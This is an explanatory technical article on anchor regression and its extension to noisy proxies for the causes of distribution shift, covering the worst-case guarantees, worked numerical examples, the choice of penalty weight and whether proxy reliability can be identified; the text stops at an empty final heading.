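# Robust prediction when the causes of distribution shift are unobserved or measured only by noisy proxies

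## What does anchor regression guarantee when the shift variable is recorded?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. For example, a hospital might fit a model to predict patients' long-term health from measurements of their current health. A clinic in another region then adopts the model, but its patients smoke more or have poorer access to care. Both factors affect the measurements and also affect later health directly, so the relation between the measurements and later health differs at the clinic, and the model's errors can grow. If the hospital never recorded smoking or access to care, its analysts cannot measure how strongly the errors depend on them.

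AI developers are often in the hospital's position, because other people collected much of their training data for some other purpose and kept only what that purpose required. Developers also have to decide what to record before they know where the system will run and what will be different there.

Statisticians can protect a predictor against such a change if the training data include the factor that changes. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this case. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to noisy proxies for the factor, which give less protection. The health example comes from this second paper. The guarantee for a recorded factor is the benchmark for weaker guarantees.

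### The linear causal model

Let A be the shift variable, the factor whose distribution differs between training and deployment. A may have several components, such as smoking and access to care. X stands for the measurements the predictor uses, Y for the outcome, and H for any hidden variables that affect X or Y. A is needed for training but not in deployment.

A linear structural causal model is a set of linear equations that give each variable as a sum of contributions from its causes plus random noise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write all of them at once:

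(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + M·A + ε

The matrix B holds the effects of X, Y and H on one another, M holds the effects of A on each of them, and ε is the noise. All variables have mean zero in training, and ε is independent of A. Nothing in the model causes A, which is why the method's name calls it an anchor. Provided the matrix I − B has an inverse (I is the identity matrix), the equations have one solution:

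(X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹(M·A + ε)

Apart from linearity, these assumptions are fairly permissive. X and Y may share hidden causes and even influence each other in a loop. A may act on Y directly or through H. The older method of instrumental variables, which uses an outside source of variation in X to estimate the causal effect of X on Y, rules out both of these routes from A to Y. Smoking could not serve as that source because it harms long-term health by many routes besides the measured one.

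An intervention on A, written do(A := ν), replaces A with a random or fixed value ν that is independent of ε, and leaves B, M and the noise distribution unchanged. The clinic with more smokers is an example. A clinic that also calibrates its instruments differently is outside the model unless the analysts include calibration as a component of A.

A linear predictor multiplies the measurements X by a coefficient vector b, and its residual is R(b) = Y − bᵀX. Ordinary least squares picks the b with the smallest average squared residual in training, E[R(b)²]. Its objective has no separate term for how the residual depends on A.

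### The loss and the worst case

Anchor regression adds a penalty to the squared error:

loss(b) = E[R(b)²] + λ·E[(E[R(b) | A])²]

The inner expectation E[R(b) | A] is the average residual among people who share a value of A. If the model predicts outcomes that are too good for heavy smokers and too bad for non-smokers, these averages differ from zero and the penalty is positive. The weight λ ≥ −1 sets how much the penalty counts.

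The central theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, in the notation of Oberst and colleagues, equates this loss with a worst case. For every b, it is the largest mean squared error that b can suffer under any intervention ν with

E[ννᵀ] ⪯ (1 + λ)·E[AAᵀ]

For a single shift variable, the condition requires the second moment of ν (its variance plus its squared mean) to be at most (1 + λ) times the second moment of A in training. With several components, ⪯ means that the same inequality must hold for every weighted sum of the components. The interventions that satisfy the condition form the robustness set.

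The proof takes a few lines. Since the equations are linear, the residual is a weighted sum of noise and shift. Let w be the vector of weights, namely the row of (I − B)⁻¹ that belongs to Y minus the rows that belong to X, each multiplied by its coefficient in b. In training,

R(b) = wᵀε + wᵀM·A

The noise averages to zero at every value of A, so E[R(b) | A] = wᵀM·A. Squaring this and averaging over A gives the penalty, P(b) = wᵀM·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀw. The squared error in training splits in the same way, because the cross term between independent, mean-zero quantities vanishes:

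E[R(b)²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + P(b)

Now intervene. The weights w and the noise stay the same and ν takes the place of A, so the error becomes

E[(wᵀε)²] + wᵀM·E[ννᵀ]·Mᵀw

Only the second term depends on the intervention, and the condition on ν caps it at (1 + λ)·P(b). The error is therefore at most E[(wᵀε)²] + (1 + λ)·P(b), which equals E[R(b)²] + λ·P(b), the anchor regression loss.

Multiplying A by √(1 + λ), while keeping it independent of the noise, reaches the cap. Oberst and colleagues show that a suitable fixed value of ν also reaches it, so the worst case may also be a population in which everybody has the same extreme value of A.

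The same stretched A reaches the cap for every b, so minimising the worst case is the same as running least squares on a population whose A varies more than in training. To compute the estimate, Rothenhäusler and colleagues split X and Y into the part that A predicts linearly and the remainder, multiply the first part by √(1 + λ), add the remainder back, and run least squares on the result. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid.

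Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows that the theorem still holds if A and the noise are only uncorrelated in the training data, rather than independent. The penalty then uses the best linear prediction of the residual from A instead of the conditional average, and the same proof works. The weaker assumption is useful in practice because outcomes may be more erratic at one hospital than at another. But the intervention ν must still be independent of the noise, and the guarantee averages the noise over the training population. A hospital with unusually erratic outcomes can therefore exceed the bound even when its value of A is well inside the robustness set.

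### A worked example

Oberst and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in their supplement that shows the whole trade-off. Let A have variance 1 in training, and let

X = A + ε_X and Y = A + ε_Y

where both noise terms have variance 1 and are independent of A and of each other. X has no effect on Y here. The two correlate only because A drives both. The residual of a predictor with coefficient b is (1 − b)·A + ε_Y − b·ε_X, so if A has second moment s in deployment, the mean squared error is

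(1 − b)²·s + b² + 1

The first term is the share of A that the predictor fails to track, the second is noise from X that the predictor carries into its output, and the 1 is noise in Y that no predictor can remove. Raising b shrinks the first term and inflates the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best coefficient for a known s, which is b = s/(s + 1), or s/(s + σ_X²) if the noise in X has variance σ_X². (The supplement prints the noise variance of Y in that denominator. This is a misprint, since the noise in Y adds the same amount to the error whatever b is.)

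Least squares uses the training value s = 1 and returns b = 0.5. Anchor regression with λ = 5 guards against second moments up to 6 and returns b = 6/7.

| Penalty weight | b | Error if s = 0 | Error if s = 1 (training) | Error if s = 6 | Error if s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 21.00 |
| λ = 0 (least squares) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| λ = 5 | 6/7 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
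| λ → ∞ | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If there is no shift, anchor regression with λ = 5 has a squared error about 0.26 higher than least squares. If the second moment of A rises to 6, its error is 0.89 lower. The two predictors have equal error at a second moment of about 2.1, so anchor regression does better once the second moment of A has roughly doubled. The second moment can rise through a wider spread of A or a change in its average. For example, a population in which everyone has A = 2.45 has a second moment of 6 and no variance.

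When λ = 0, anchor regression is least squares. By the theorem, least squares minimises the worst-case error over all interventions whose second moment is no larger than that of A in training. It has no such guarantee for larger interventions.

At λ = −1 the robustness set shrinks to the single intervention ν = 0. The penalty cancels the part of the squared error that comes from A, so the method fits only what remains of X and Y after regressing each on A. Statisticians call this partialling out, or adjusting for, A. In the worked example it finds b = 0, the true causal effect of X on Y, but it has the largest error in the table whenever A varies more than in training.

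As λ goes to infinity, the penalty dominates and the estimate approaches a coefficient at which A does not predict the residual. Here that coefficient is b = 1. The residual is then ε_Y − ε_X, which does not depend on A, so the error stays at 2.00 however A shifts.

### Why full invariance can be too cautious

Several lines of research seek a predictor whose residual has the same distribution under every intervention on A. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that such a b exists exactly when some b makes the residual uncorrelated with A. This condition gives one linear equation for each component of A and one unknown for each measurement in X, so with five shifting factors and two measurements there is usually no solution. The penalty then has a positive minimum, and the worst-case error of every predictor grows without limit as λ rises, though the guarantee at each finite λ still holds.

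An invariant predictor can be a poor choice even where one exists. In the worked example, b = 1 has a larger error than b = 6/7 until the second moment of A exceeds 13, more than twice the level that λ = 5 was meant to prepare for. Below 13, the invariant predictor loses more by passing on all the noise in X than it gains by following A fully. Oberst and colleagues argue that invariance may therefore be undesirable even when it is achievable, and the example supports them for shifts of moderate size. The case for invariance is stronger when the shift can't be bounded, because the error of every other coefficient grows with s, however slowly.

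Rothenhäusler and colleagues make a similar point with an example in which the invariant coefficient is also the causal one. A takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, a hidden variable H confounds X and Y, and

X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

with H and both noise terms of variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1. Because A reaches Y only through X, the limit λ → ∞ recovers that effect. Least squares gives about 1.67 and partialling out gives 2, since both also pick up the influence of H. The test population then replaces A by the fixed value 1.8. Working the equations through, the causal coefficient has a mean squared error of 5.00 there, least squares 4.66 and partialling out 6.24. Anchor regression with λ = 4 uses b = 9/7 and has an error of 4.28. The causal coefficient overtakes least squares only when the fixed value passes 2, and overtakes anchor regression with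 λ = 4 only when it passes about 3.5.

The causal coefficient is safe against interventions on X, but it can predict poorly under other shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues construct a case where the shift acts on the hidden confounder H, and there the causal coefficient does worse than least squares, partialling out and anchor regression with λ = 4 at every shift size they plot. In the simpler worked example above, the causal effect of X on Y is zero and the invariant coefficient is 1. A clinic that used the causal coefficient would therefore ignore X, and its errors would include the full variation of A. When the shifting factor affects the outcome directly, as smoking does, the causal and invariant predictors differ, and neither is best for a shift of moderate size.

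### The shape of the robustness set and the choice of λ

The penalty weight λ changes the size of the robustness set but not its shape, which depends on how A varied in training. Suppose that smoking and access to care are uncorrelated, with training variances of 1 and 0.1. At λ = 5, the set contains a fixed shift of up to 2.45 in smoking alone or up to 0.77 in access to care alone. If both shift, each shift must be smaller. If access to care is what will change at the clinic, the method offers little protection because access varied little in the hospital's data. The only remedy within the method is a larger λ, which also adds unneeded protection against shifts in smoking. Londschien notes the same difficulty for shifts that are large but rare in the training data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that adding more components to A also has a drawback, because guarding against shifts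 that never occur makes the predictor needlessly conservative.

The theorem does not specify how large λ should be. If X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, λ can be interpreted without a causal model. The mean squared error among people who share a value of A varies with that value, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the anchor regression loss equals a quantile of this error across values of A. 1 + λ is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the 95th percentile corresponds to λ of about 2.8, and λ = 5 corresponds to roughly the 98.6th. An analyst can therefore choose λ by deciding which percentile of error across these groups to minimize.

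Real data are rarely Gaussian, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on this formula. They recommend cross-validation in which no value of A appears in both the training and test data. This means fitting the predictor for a range of λ and keeping the λ that minimizes the chosen quantile of the error on the held-out values of A.

The original anchor regression paper tests the method as a predictor on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. It predicts the square root of the count from temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the calendar day as A. For the 90th percentile of the daily errors, the best penalty weight λ was about 1, compared with the 1.7 suggested by the Gaussian formula, and using it lowered that percentile by 10 per cent relative to least squares. For the 5th percentile, which represents the easiest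 days, the best weight was about −0.65. As the theory predicts, heavier penalties helped on the bad days and slightly hurt on the good ones. Both weights were selected on the test data, so the 10 per cent is closer to what a well-tuned penalty can achieve than to what an analyst should expect in advance. Tuning λ this way also assumes that future days will differ from one another in much the same way as the recorded days did.

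## How much protection remains with one noisy proxy?

The bicycle analysts knew the calendar day of every count, but the hospital never recorded access to care. Its files may contain proxies for it, such as patients' self-reported income or their distance from the nearest clinic, both examples given by Oberst and colleagues. Proxy anchor regression uses such a proxy, W, in place of A. The computation stays the same, and the hospital needs W only for training. However, the guarantee is weaker, covering smaller shifts as the proxy gets noisier.

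### The proxy assumption

Oberst and colleagues keep the linear causal model and add one equation for the proxy:

W = βᵀA + ε_W

W may have several components, such as income and distance. The matrix β gives the weight of each component of A in each component of W. The noise ε_W has mean zero and is independent of A and of the noise ε in X, Y and H.

The units of W don't matter, because the penalty depends only on what W can predict. Centring W removes any constant error, such as every patient overstating income by the same amount. But an error related to the outcome is harmful. Suppose illness lowers income and the hospital asks about income afterwards. In the worked example, where X = A + ε_X and Y = A + ε_Y, let the proxy be W = A + 0.3·ε_Y plus independent noise. The residual is (1 − b)·A + ε_Y − b·ε_X, and its covariance with W is 1 − b + 0.3. A very heavy penalty then drives b to 1.3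 instead of the invariant value 1. At a second moment of 6, the squared error is 3.23, compared with 2.75 for least squares.

### The theorem and its proof

The proxy version of the loss is

loss_W(b) = E[R(b)²] + λ·E[(best linear prediction of R(b) from W)²]

Theorem 1 of Oberst and colleagues equates this loss, for every b, with the largest mean squared error under any intervention ν that satisfies

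E[ννᵀ] ⪯ E[AAᵀ] + λΩ, where Ω = E[AWᵀ]·E[WWᵀ]⁻¹·E[WAᵀ]

The matrix Ω is the part of A's covariance that W predicts linearly. To compute it, one would regress A on W and take the covariance of the fitted values. The hospital can't do this, because it has no record of A.

The proof follows the one for a recorded A. The residual is still a weighted sum of noise and shift, R(b) = wᵀε + cᵀA, where c = Mᵀw collects the sensitivity of the residual to each component of A. W is uncorrelated with ε, so W can predict the residual only through A:

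E[R(b)·Wᵀ] = cᵀE[AWᵀ]

The mean square of a best linear prediction is this covariance times E[WWᵀ]⁻¹ times the covariance again, which gives cᵀΩc. The squared error in training is E[(wᵀε)²] + cᵀE[AAᵀ]c, as before. Adding λ times the penalty gives

loss_W(b) = E[(wᵀε)²] + cᵀ(E[AAᵀ] + λΩ)c

Under an intervention, E[ννᵀ] takes the place of the bracket, and the rest of the earlier proof applies unchanged.

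When A is recorded, the bound is E[AAᵀ] + λE[AAᵀ]. With a noisy proxy, Ω replaces the second E[AAᵀ]. The difference E[AAᵀ] − Ω is the covariance of the error in predicting A from W, so it is positive semidefinite. For positive λ, the proxy's robustness set therefore lies inside the set for a recorded A, and it contains every intervention that least squares covers. The guarantee is the same as that of least squares if the proxy is worthless, and the same as that of anchor regression if it is perfect.

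### One shift variable

For a single shift variable with variance 1 in training, Ω is the reliability ratio ρ, the share of the proxy's variance that comes from A. It is also the squared correlation between W and A. The bound on the second moment becomes 1 + λρ, and in the worked example the best coefficient for a second moment s is s/(s + 1). With λ = 5:

| Reliability ρ | Bound, 1 + 5ρ | b | Error in training | Error if s = 6 | Error if s = 20 | Minimised loss |
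|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.52 | 2.32 | 4.56 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 1.78 |
| 1 (A recorded) | 6 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 2.14 | 1.86 |

Noise in the proxy affects the error less than it affects the bound. At ρ = 0.5 the proxy gives only half of the extra range that λ = 5 was meant to provide, yet at s = 6 it keeps about 95 per cent of the improvement over least squares. Even at ρ = 0.1 it keeps about 48 per cent. This is because the error is quadratic in b and therefore flat near its minimum, so a coefficient of 0.78 does nearly as well as 0.86. Noise matters more when shifts are larger. At s = 20 the proxy with ρ = 0.1 has more than twice the error of anchor regression with A recorded.

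The last column can mislead an analyst who treats W as if it were A, because the analyst will read the minimised loss as the worst-case error for second moments up to 6. With ρ = 0.1, the minimised loss is 1.60, but the true error at 6 is 2.32. The minimised loss falls as the proxy gets noisier, so noisier proxies give more false reassurance.

Noise also weakens adjustment for A (the case λ = −1), which returns b = 0 when A is recorded. With ρ = 0.5, the bound is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the method returns b = 1/3, because half of A's variance remains after the adjustment and X is still correlated with it.

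An analyst who knew ρ could restore the bound by dividing the intended λ by ρ. Setting λ = 10 for ρ = 0.5, or λ = 50 for ρ = 0.1, gives b = 6/7 again. But the training data do not generally determine ρ, as Oberst and colleagues note.

### Several shift variables and uneven noise

When A has several components, rescaling λ corrects for the noise only if the proxy is equally reliable in every direction. In that case Ω is ρ·E[AAᵀ], and the robustness set shrinks without changing shape. Oberst and colleagues give the example of two components, access to primary care and housing stability. A hospital may measure one well and the other badly.

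Suppose that the two components are independent, each with variance 1, and that each has its own proxy, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At λ = 5, recording A would give a bound of 6 on each component, while the proxies give bounds of 5.5 and 1.5. Increasing λ to 50 raises the second bound to 6 but also raises the first to 46. The ratio of the first bound to the second grows from 3.7 at λ = 5 to 7.7 at λ = 50, and it approaches 9, the ratio of the reliabilities, as λ increases further. A single λ cannot correct this imbalance. A separate weight for each proxy could, but the analyst would need to know the reliabilities already.

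An extension of the worked example shows how the overprotection harms prediction. Let X₁ = A₁ + ε₁, X₂ = A₂ + ε₂ and Y = A₁ + A₂ + ε_Y, with all noise variances equal to 1. We can then calculate the two coefficients separately.

| Method | b₁ | b₂ | Error in training | Error if both second moments are 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| A recorded, λ = 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 2.51 | 2.71 |
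| Proxies, λ = 5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 2.26 | 3.18 |
| Proxies, λ = 50 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 2.71 | 2.82 |

Compared with recording A, the heavier penalty seems to make predictions only slightly worse here, by 0.11 under the shift that the analyst planned for and by 0.20 in training. This is because X₁ measures A₁ fairly well, so relying on it too much does little harm.

If the noise in X₁ instead has variance 10, setting λ = 50 gives a predictor that does worse than one that ignores X₁, both in training and under the shift. When the second moment of A₁ under the shift is 6, the best coefficient on X₁ is 6/16, and the part of the error that involves A₁ and X₁ is 3.75 under the shift and 1.80 in training. At λ = 50 the coefficient rises to 46/56, and that part of the error rises to 6.94 under the shift and 6.78 in training. Dropping X₁ would give 6 under the shift and 1 in training. A large λ guards against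 enormous shifts in A₁ by making the prediction track A₁ as closely as possible, which also passes the noise in X₁ into the prediction.

### Complete invariance survives the noise

Using a noisy proxy reduces protection against bounded shifts. For protection against shifts of any size, an analyst can use the proxy W as if it were A, provided that W has full rank. This means that every weighted sum of A's components is correlated with W, which requires W to have at least as many components as A.

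A predictor is invariant when its residual doesn't respond to A, which means c = 0. The penalty is cᵀE[AAᵀ]c when A is recorded and cᵀΩc when a proxy is used instead. If the proxy has full rank, Ω is positive definite, and both penalties are zero for exactly the same coefficients. As λ goes to infinity, both methods pick the invariant coefficient with the smallest training error.

In the one-dimensional case, econometricians know from work on instrumental variables that a noisy measurement of a valid but unrecorded instrument A can serve as a surrogate instrument. Take the confounded example of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, where X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y, and let W be A plus independent noise. The instrumental-variable estimate is the covariance of W with Y divided by the covariance of W with X. Both covariances equal the variance of A, however noisy W is, so the estimate is 1,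 the causal effect. The noise does not cancel under a bounded penalty, which weighs the predictable part of the residual against the total error, because noise in W shrinks only the predictable part.

The equivalence holds in the population, but in a finite sample a noisier proxy gives a less precise estimate. In the first worked example, the standard error of the invariant coefficient estimated from n observations is about √(2/(nρ)). With 1,000 patients, this is 0.045 if A is recorded and 0.14 if ρ = 0.1, so getting the same precision with the noisy proxy requires ten times as many patients.

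The equivalence also requires an invariant coefficient. Without one, the two limits minimise different quantities, cᵀE[AAᵀ]c and cᵀΩc, and the second gives more weight to the factors that the proxies measure well.

A noisy proxy therefore still allows invariance where it is achievable, but it weakens the compromise between accuracy and robustness. That compromise is the reason to choose anchor regression over an instrumental-variable method.

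### Group labels as proxies

Many datasets do not measure the shifting factor and record only a label such as the hospital, city or experimental batch. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest coding this label as indicator variables and using them as A. The penalty is then the average of the groups' squared mean residuals, weighted by group size. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) also treats the environment label as the shift variable and argues that it is often reasonable to assume that nothing else in the model causes the label.

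A hospital's code does not itself make patients ill. If smoking is the factor that matters, the code is a proxy for smoking, but not of the form that Theorem 1 assumes, because it is not smoking plus independent noise. However, the proof used only one property of W, that it is uncorrelated with ε. The result for labels is inferred from that proof, while Oberst and colleagues state their theorem for the linear form.

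The best prediction of smoking from a hospital code is the hospital's average, so Ω is the covariance of the hospital averages, also called the between-group covariance of A. For a single factor with variance 1, ρ is the share of the variance that lies between hospitals. If this share is 0.2, as it might be when every hospital treats both smokers and non-smokers but in somewhat different proportions, λ = 5 gives a bound of 2 instead of 6. In the first worked example, b is then 2/3 and the error at a second moment of 6 is 2.11, compared with 1.86 if A were recorded.

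How bad this is depends on the shift the analyst expects. The bound of 2 consists of 0.8 for the variation within hospitals, which the penalty does not affect, and 0.2 × 6 for the variation between them. If the new clinic has the same spread of smoking among its patients as the old hospitals and differs only in its average, that average can lie up to 1.10 from zero, or 2.45 standard deviations of the hospital averages, and stay within the bound. Recording the averages would give the same limit. Using the label therefore loses no protection for another hospital of the same general kind, but it does lose protection against changes on the scale of differences between individuals, such as deployment in a clinic that treats only heavy smokers.

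The label must be uncorrelated with the noise, but this condition restricts only averages, so hospitals may still differ in how variable their outcomes are, as in Londschien's version of the theorem. The condition fails if hospitals differ on average for some reason outside A, such as instrument calibration. The analyst can then treat calibration as another component of A. The code predicts a hospital-wide calibration error perfectly but smoking only in part, so λ = 5 multiplies the allowed second moment by 6 for calibration and by 2 for smoking. The robustness set is again uneven, for the same reason as with two proxies of unequal quality.

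A label with K groups has at most K − 1 independent contrasts, so a label that separates two hospitals can protect at most one direction. Finer labels, such as wards, add contrasts and usually raise the between-group share. They also add noise, because the chance errors of individual members affect the average of a small group. If every record is its own group, each group's mean residual is the record's own residual, so the loss becomes (1 + λ)·E[R²], and least squares minimises it for every λ above −1.

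Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tried several kinds of label on data from about 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With the database as the label, linear anchor regression reduced the squared error by roughly 1 to 3 per cent on three of the unseen databases. For lactate, another blood marker, they also tried a finer label that combined the database with ward, insurance, admission type and year, and they tried diagnosis codes and patient identifiers as separate labels. Every choice of label could lower the error on the same three databases: one in Salzburg, one around Chicago and one from a children's hospital in China.

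The diagnosis codes are the most informative case because they violate the condition on the noise. Hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, when the patient's condition has already influenced them. The gains persisted anyway, which is some evidence that the method can still work under a moderate violation. However, these are the gains achievable with a well-chosen penalty weight λ. Cross-validation across the training databases typically chose λ between 0 and 3, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the most dissimilar databases.

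A label is useless if the groups have the same average of A, even if they differ in its spread. Suppose that in the first worked example, A has an average of zero in each of two equally sized hospitals, with a variance of 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. The between-group variance is zero, so the method returns the least squares coefficient of 0.5 whatever λ is. The data still contain information about the shift, and *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that uses it by comparing the second moments of X and Y between two environments instead of the average residuals. The paper's worst-case guarantee requires finite second moments but no causal model.

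For these two hospitals, their method with penalty weight λ guards against second moments of A up to 1 + λ/2. At λ = 5 this bound is 3.5, the same as with a proxy of reliability 0.5, and b is again 0.78. Because the penalty responds to any difference in second moments, it can also move b in the opposite direction. If the second hospital had noisier instruments and the same spread of A, the variance of X would differ between the hospitals but its covariance with Y would not, and a heavy penalty would drive b towards 0.

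## Can the noise in a single proxy be learned from the data?

An analyst needs to know ρ to correct λ for the noise in a proxy. The hospital holds X, Y and W for every patient, but Oberst and colleagues show that its analysts cannot, in general, estimate ρ from these three variables, even with unlimited data. The analysts can estimate a lower bound on ρ, which limits how far they could need to raise λ.

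### Seven parameters and six moments

The argument uses a small model in which every variable is Gaussian with mean zero:

W = β_W·A + ε_W

X = β_X·A + ε_X

Y = α·X + β_Y·A + ε_Y

The noise terms are independent of A and of each other. We set the variance of A to 1, since its units are arbitrary. That leaves seven unknown parameters: the three weights on A, the causal effect α of X on Y, and the three noise variances.

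Three variances and three covariances describe the joint distribution of X, Y and W completely. Each gives one equation, so there are six equations for seven unknowns. These equations do not determine ρ, which here equals β_W²/E[W²].

Variances cannot be negative, and that restriction might still rule out all values of ρ but one, which counting equations would not reveal. Oberst and colleagues therefore construct the competing models. They pick a value of ρ, which fixes β_W and the noise in W. The covariance of W with X then fixes β_X, and the remaining moments fix everything else. The construction fails only if one of the noise variances is negative.

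In their example X, Y and W each have variance 9, and the covariances are 3 for X and Y, 1 for X and W, and 2 for Y and W. Working the construction through for two values of ρ gives:

| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | W = 3A | W = 0.95A + ε_W |
| Measurement | X = 0.33A + ε_X | X = 1.05A + ε_X |
| Outcome | Y = 0.31X + 0.56A + ε_Y | Y = 0.10X + 2.00A + ε_Y |
| Noise variances of W, X and Y | 0, 8.89, 7.69 | 8.10, 7.89, 4.48 |

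The same weak correlations arise whether W is a perfect measure of a factor that hardly affects X and Y (ρ = 1) or a poor measure of one that affects them a great deal (ρ = 0.1), so no statistical test on X, Y and W can tell the two models apart. Oberst and colleagues find numerically that every ρ from 0.06 to 1 fits.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the observed data determines it. In this model ρ is not identified.

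### The best predictor is not identified either

The competing models would be harmless if they all led to the same predictor. The proxy estimator does give a single answer, since it depends only on observed moments:

b = (E[XY]·E[W²] + λ·E[XW]·E[YW]) / (E[X²]·E[W²] + λ·E[XW]²)

(The supplement's version of this formula omits a factor of E[XW] from the last term of both the numerator and the denominator. This does not affect the example, where E[XW] = 1.) With λ = 5, the result is 37/86, or 0.43.

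If the hospital had recorded A, anchor regression would use the same formula with ρ·E[W²] in place of E[W²]. In the example, the resulting coefficient is (27ρ + 10)/(81ρ + 5), which depends heavily on ρ. The table compares the two coefficients, taking the worst case over second moments of A up to 6.

| ρ | Causal effect α | Best b if A were recorded | Worst-case error at b = 0.43 | Lowest achievable worst-case error |
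|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 9.45 | 9.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 10.82 | 10.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 14.93 | 13.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 21.77 | 17.54 |
| 0.06 | −0.10 | 1.18 | 30.90 | 20.68 |

An analyst who treats W as if it were A calculates a worst-case error of 9.45 in every row. When ρ is at least 0.5, the mistake is small, and the proxy's coefficient is nearly as good as the best one. At ρ = 0.06, the true worst-case error is more than three times the calculated 9.45, and a better coefficient would reduce it by a third. The sign of the causal effect of X on Y also depends on ρ.

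### A lower bound on ρ

The data exclude very small values of ρ. Oberst and colleagues show that ρ must be at least the squared correlation between W and X, which is 0.012 in the example, because the variance of the noise in X cannot be negative. They check the matching condition for Y numerically. Their paper does not give a formula combining the two conditions, but one can be derived in a few lines.

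Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X and Y, and let g hold the covariances of A with X and with Y. The noise in W is uncorrelated with X and Y, so the covariances of W with them are β_W·g. The R-squared from regressing W on X and Y, meaning the share of W's variance that they predict linearly, is therefore

R²(W) = β_W²·gᵀΣ⁻¹g / E[W²] = ρ·R²(A)

Here R²(A) = gᵀΣ⁻¹g is the R-squared that the hospital would get from regressing A itself on X and Y. It cannot exceed 1, so

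ρ ≥ R²(W)

In the example the bound is 11/216, or 0.051. Covariances alone cannot give a tighter bound, because any ρ between R²(W) and 1 keeps R²(A) at or below 1 and so gives a valid model. This range always includes 1, so covariances with a single proxy can never show that the proxy is noisy.

The bound also limits how much λ must be increased to correct for noise in the proxy. The intended protection requires a penalty weight of λ/ρ, which is at most λ/R²(W). In the example, an analyst who wants the protection of λ = 5 never needs a weight above 98. But a weight of 98 raises b to 1.25 and the squared error in training from 8.08 to 15.49. If the proxy was accurate all along, the hospital gains nothing it wanted from the larger weight.

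Elsewhere the bound is much tighter. In the first worked example, where X and Y both equal A plus noise of variance 1, R²(A) is 2/3. A proxy with ρ = 0.5 then has an R²(W) of 1/3, so the analyst would raise λ to 15 when 10 would have been enough. At a second moment of 6, using 15 instead of 10 adds only 0.01 to the squared error. The hospital cannot compute R²(A), but a large R²(W) still limits how far λ must be raised. If R²(W) is 0.5, λ needs at most doubling.

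With many measurements and few patients, the R-squared in the sample exceeds the true one, so the analyst should use an adjusted or cross-validated R-squared. The bound also fails if the noise in W is related to the outcome, because X and Y then predict part of the noise. This happens, for example, when illness lowers the income that patients later report.

### Regression dilution

The same problem arises in ordinary regression with a noisy predictor. If an analyst regresses Y on W instead of A, with W in the same units as A, the slope shrinks by the factor ρ. Statisticians call this regression dilution, and Oberst and colleagues relate it to their finding that a single proxy understates the worst-case loss. In their setting the noise shrinks a penalty instead of a slope, and dividing by ρ corrects either one.

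The classical bounds on the undiluted slope follow from the same reasoning as the bound on ρ. In the example, regressing Y on W gives the lower bound, 2/9 or 0.22, which is the true slope if W is a perfect proxy. Since ρ is at least the squared correlation of W and Y, the true slope is at most Var(Y)/Cov(W, Y) = 4.5, the inverse of the slope from regressing W on Y. Adding X to the regression lowers this limit only to 4.36, so a weak proxy leaves a wide range in the classical problem too.

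### When the shift variable is not Gaussian

Covariances capture all the information in Gaussian data, but not in data from other distributions. *A Cross-Moment Approach for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kivva, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2023) studies the same arrangement of variables to estimate the causal effect of X on Y. It proves that the effect is not identified if the observed variables are jointly Gaussian, but is identified if the hidden variable is non-Gaussian and satisfies mild conditions on its moments, even when all the noise is Gaussian.

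Their method recovers the ratio β_X/β_W from higher moments, and this ratio is enough to recover ρ. If A is skewed, as income usually is, rearranging their formula gives

ρ = E[XW]·E[XW²] / (E[W²]·E[X²W])

If A is symmetric, fourth moments can replace third moments. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) extends single-proxy identification to cases where the proxy may influence X.

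So the noise cannot be learned from a single proxy when the data are Gaussian, but Oberst and colleagues' general linear model also allows other distributions. Relying on the third-moment formula in those cases is risky. Third moments are much harder to estimate precisely from a sample than covariances, and if A is close to Gaussian, the formula divides one number near zero by another. Kivva and colleagues' synthetic tests, with ten runs at each sample size, used exponential distributions, which are strongly skewed. The formula also requires the noise to be fully independent of A. If poorer patients misreport their income by larger amounts, though not in a consistent direction, the lower bound from R-squared still holds but the formula for ρ does not.

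### What a wrong guess does

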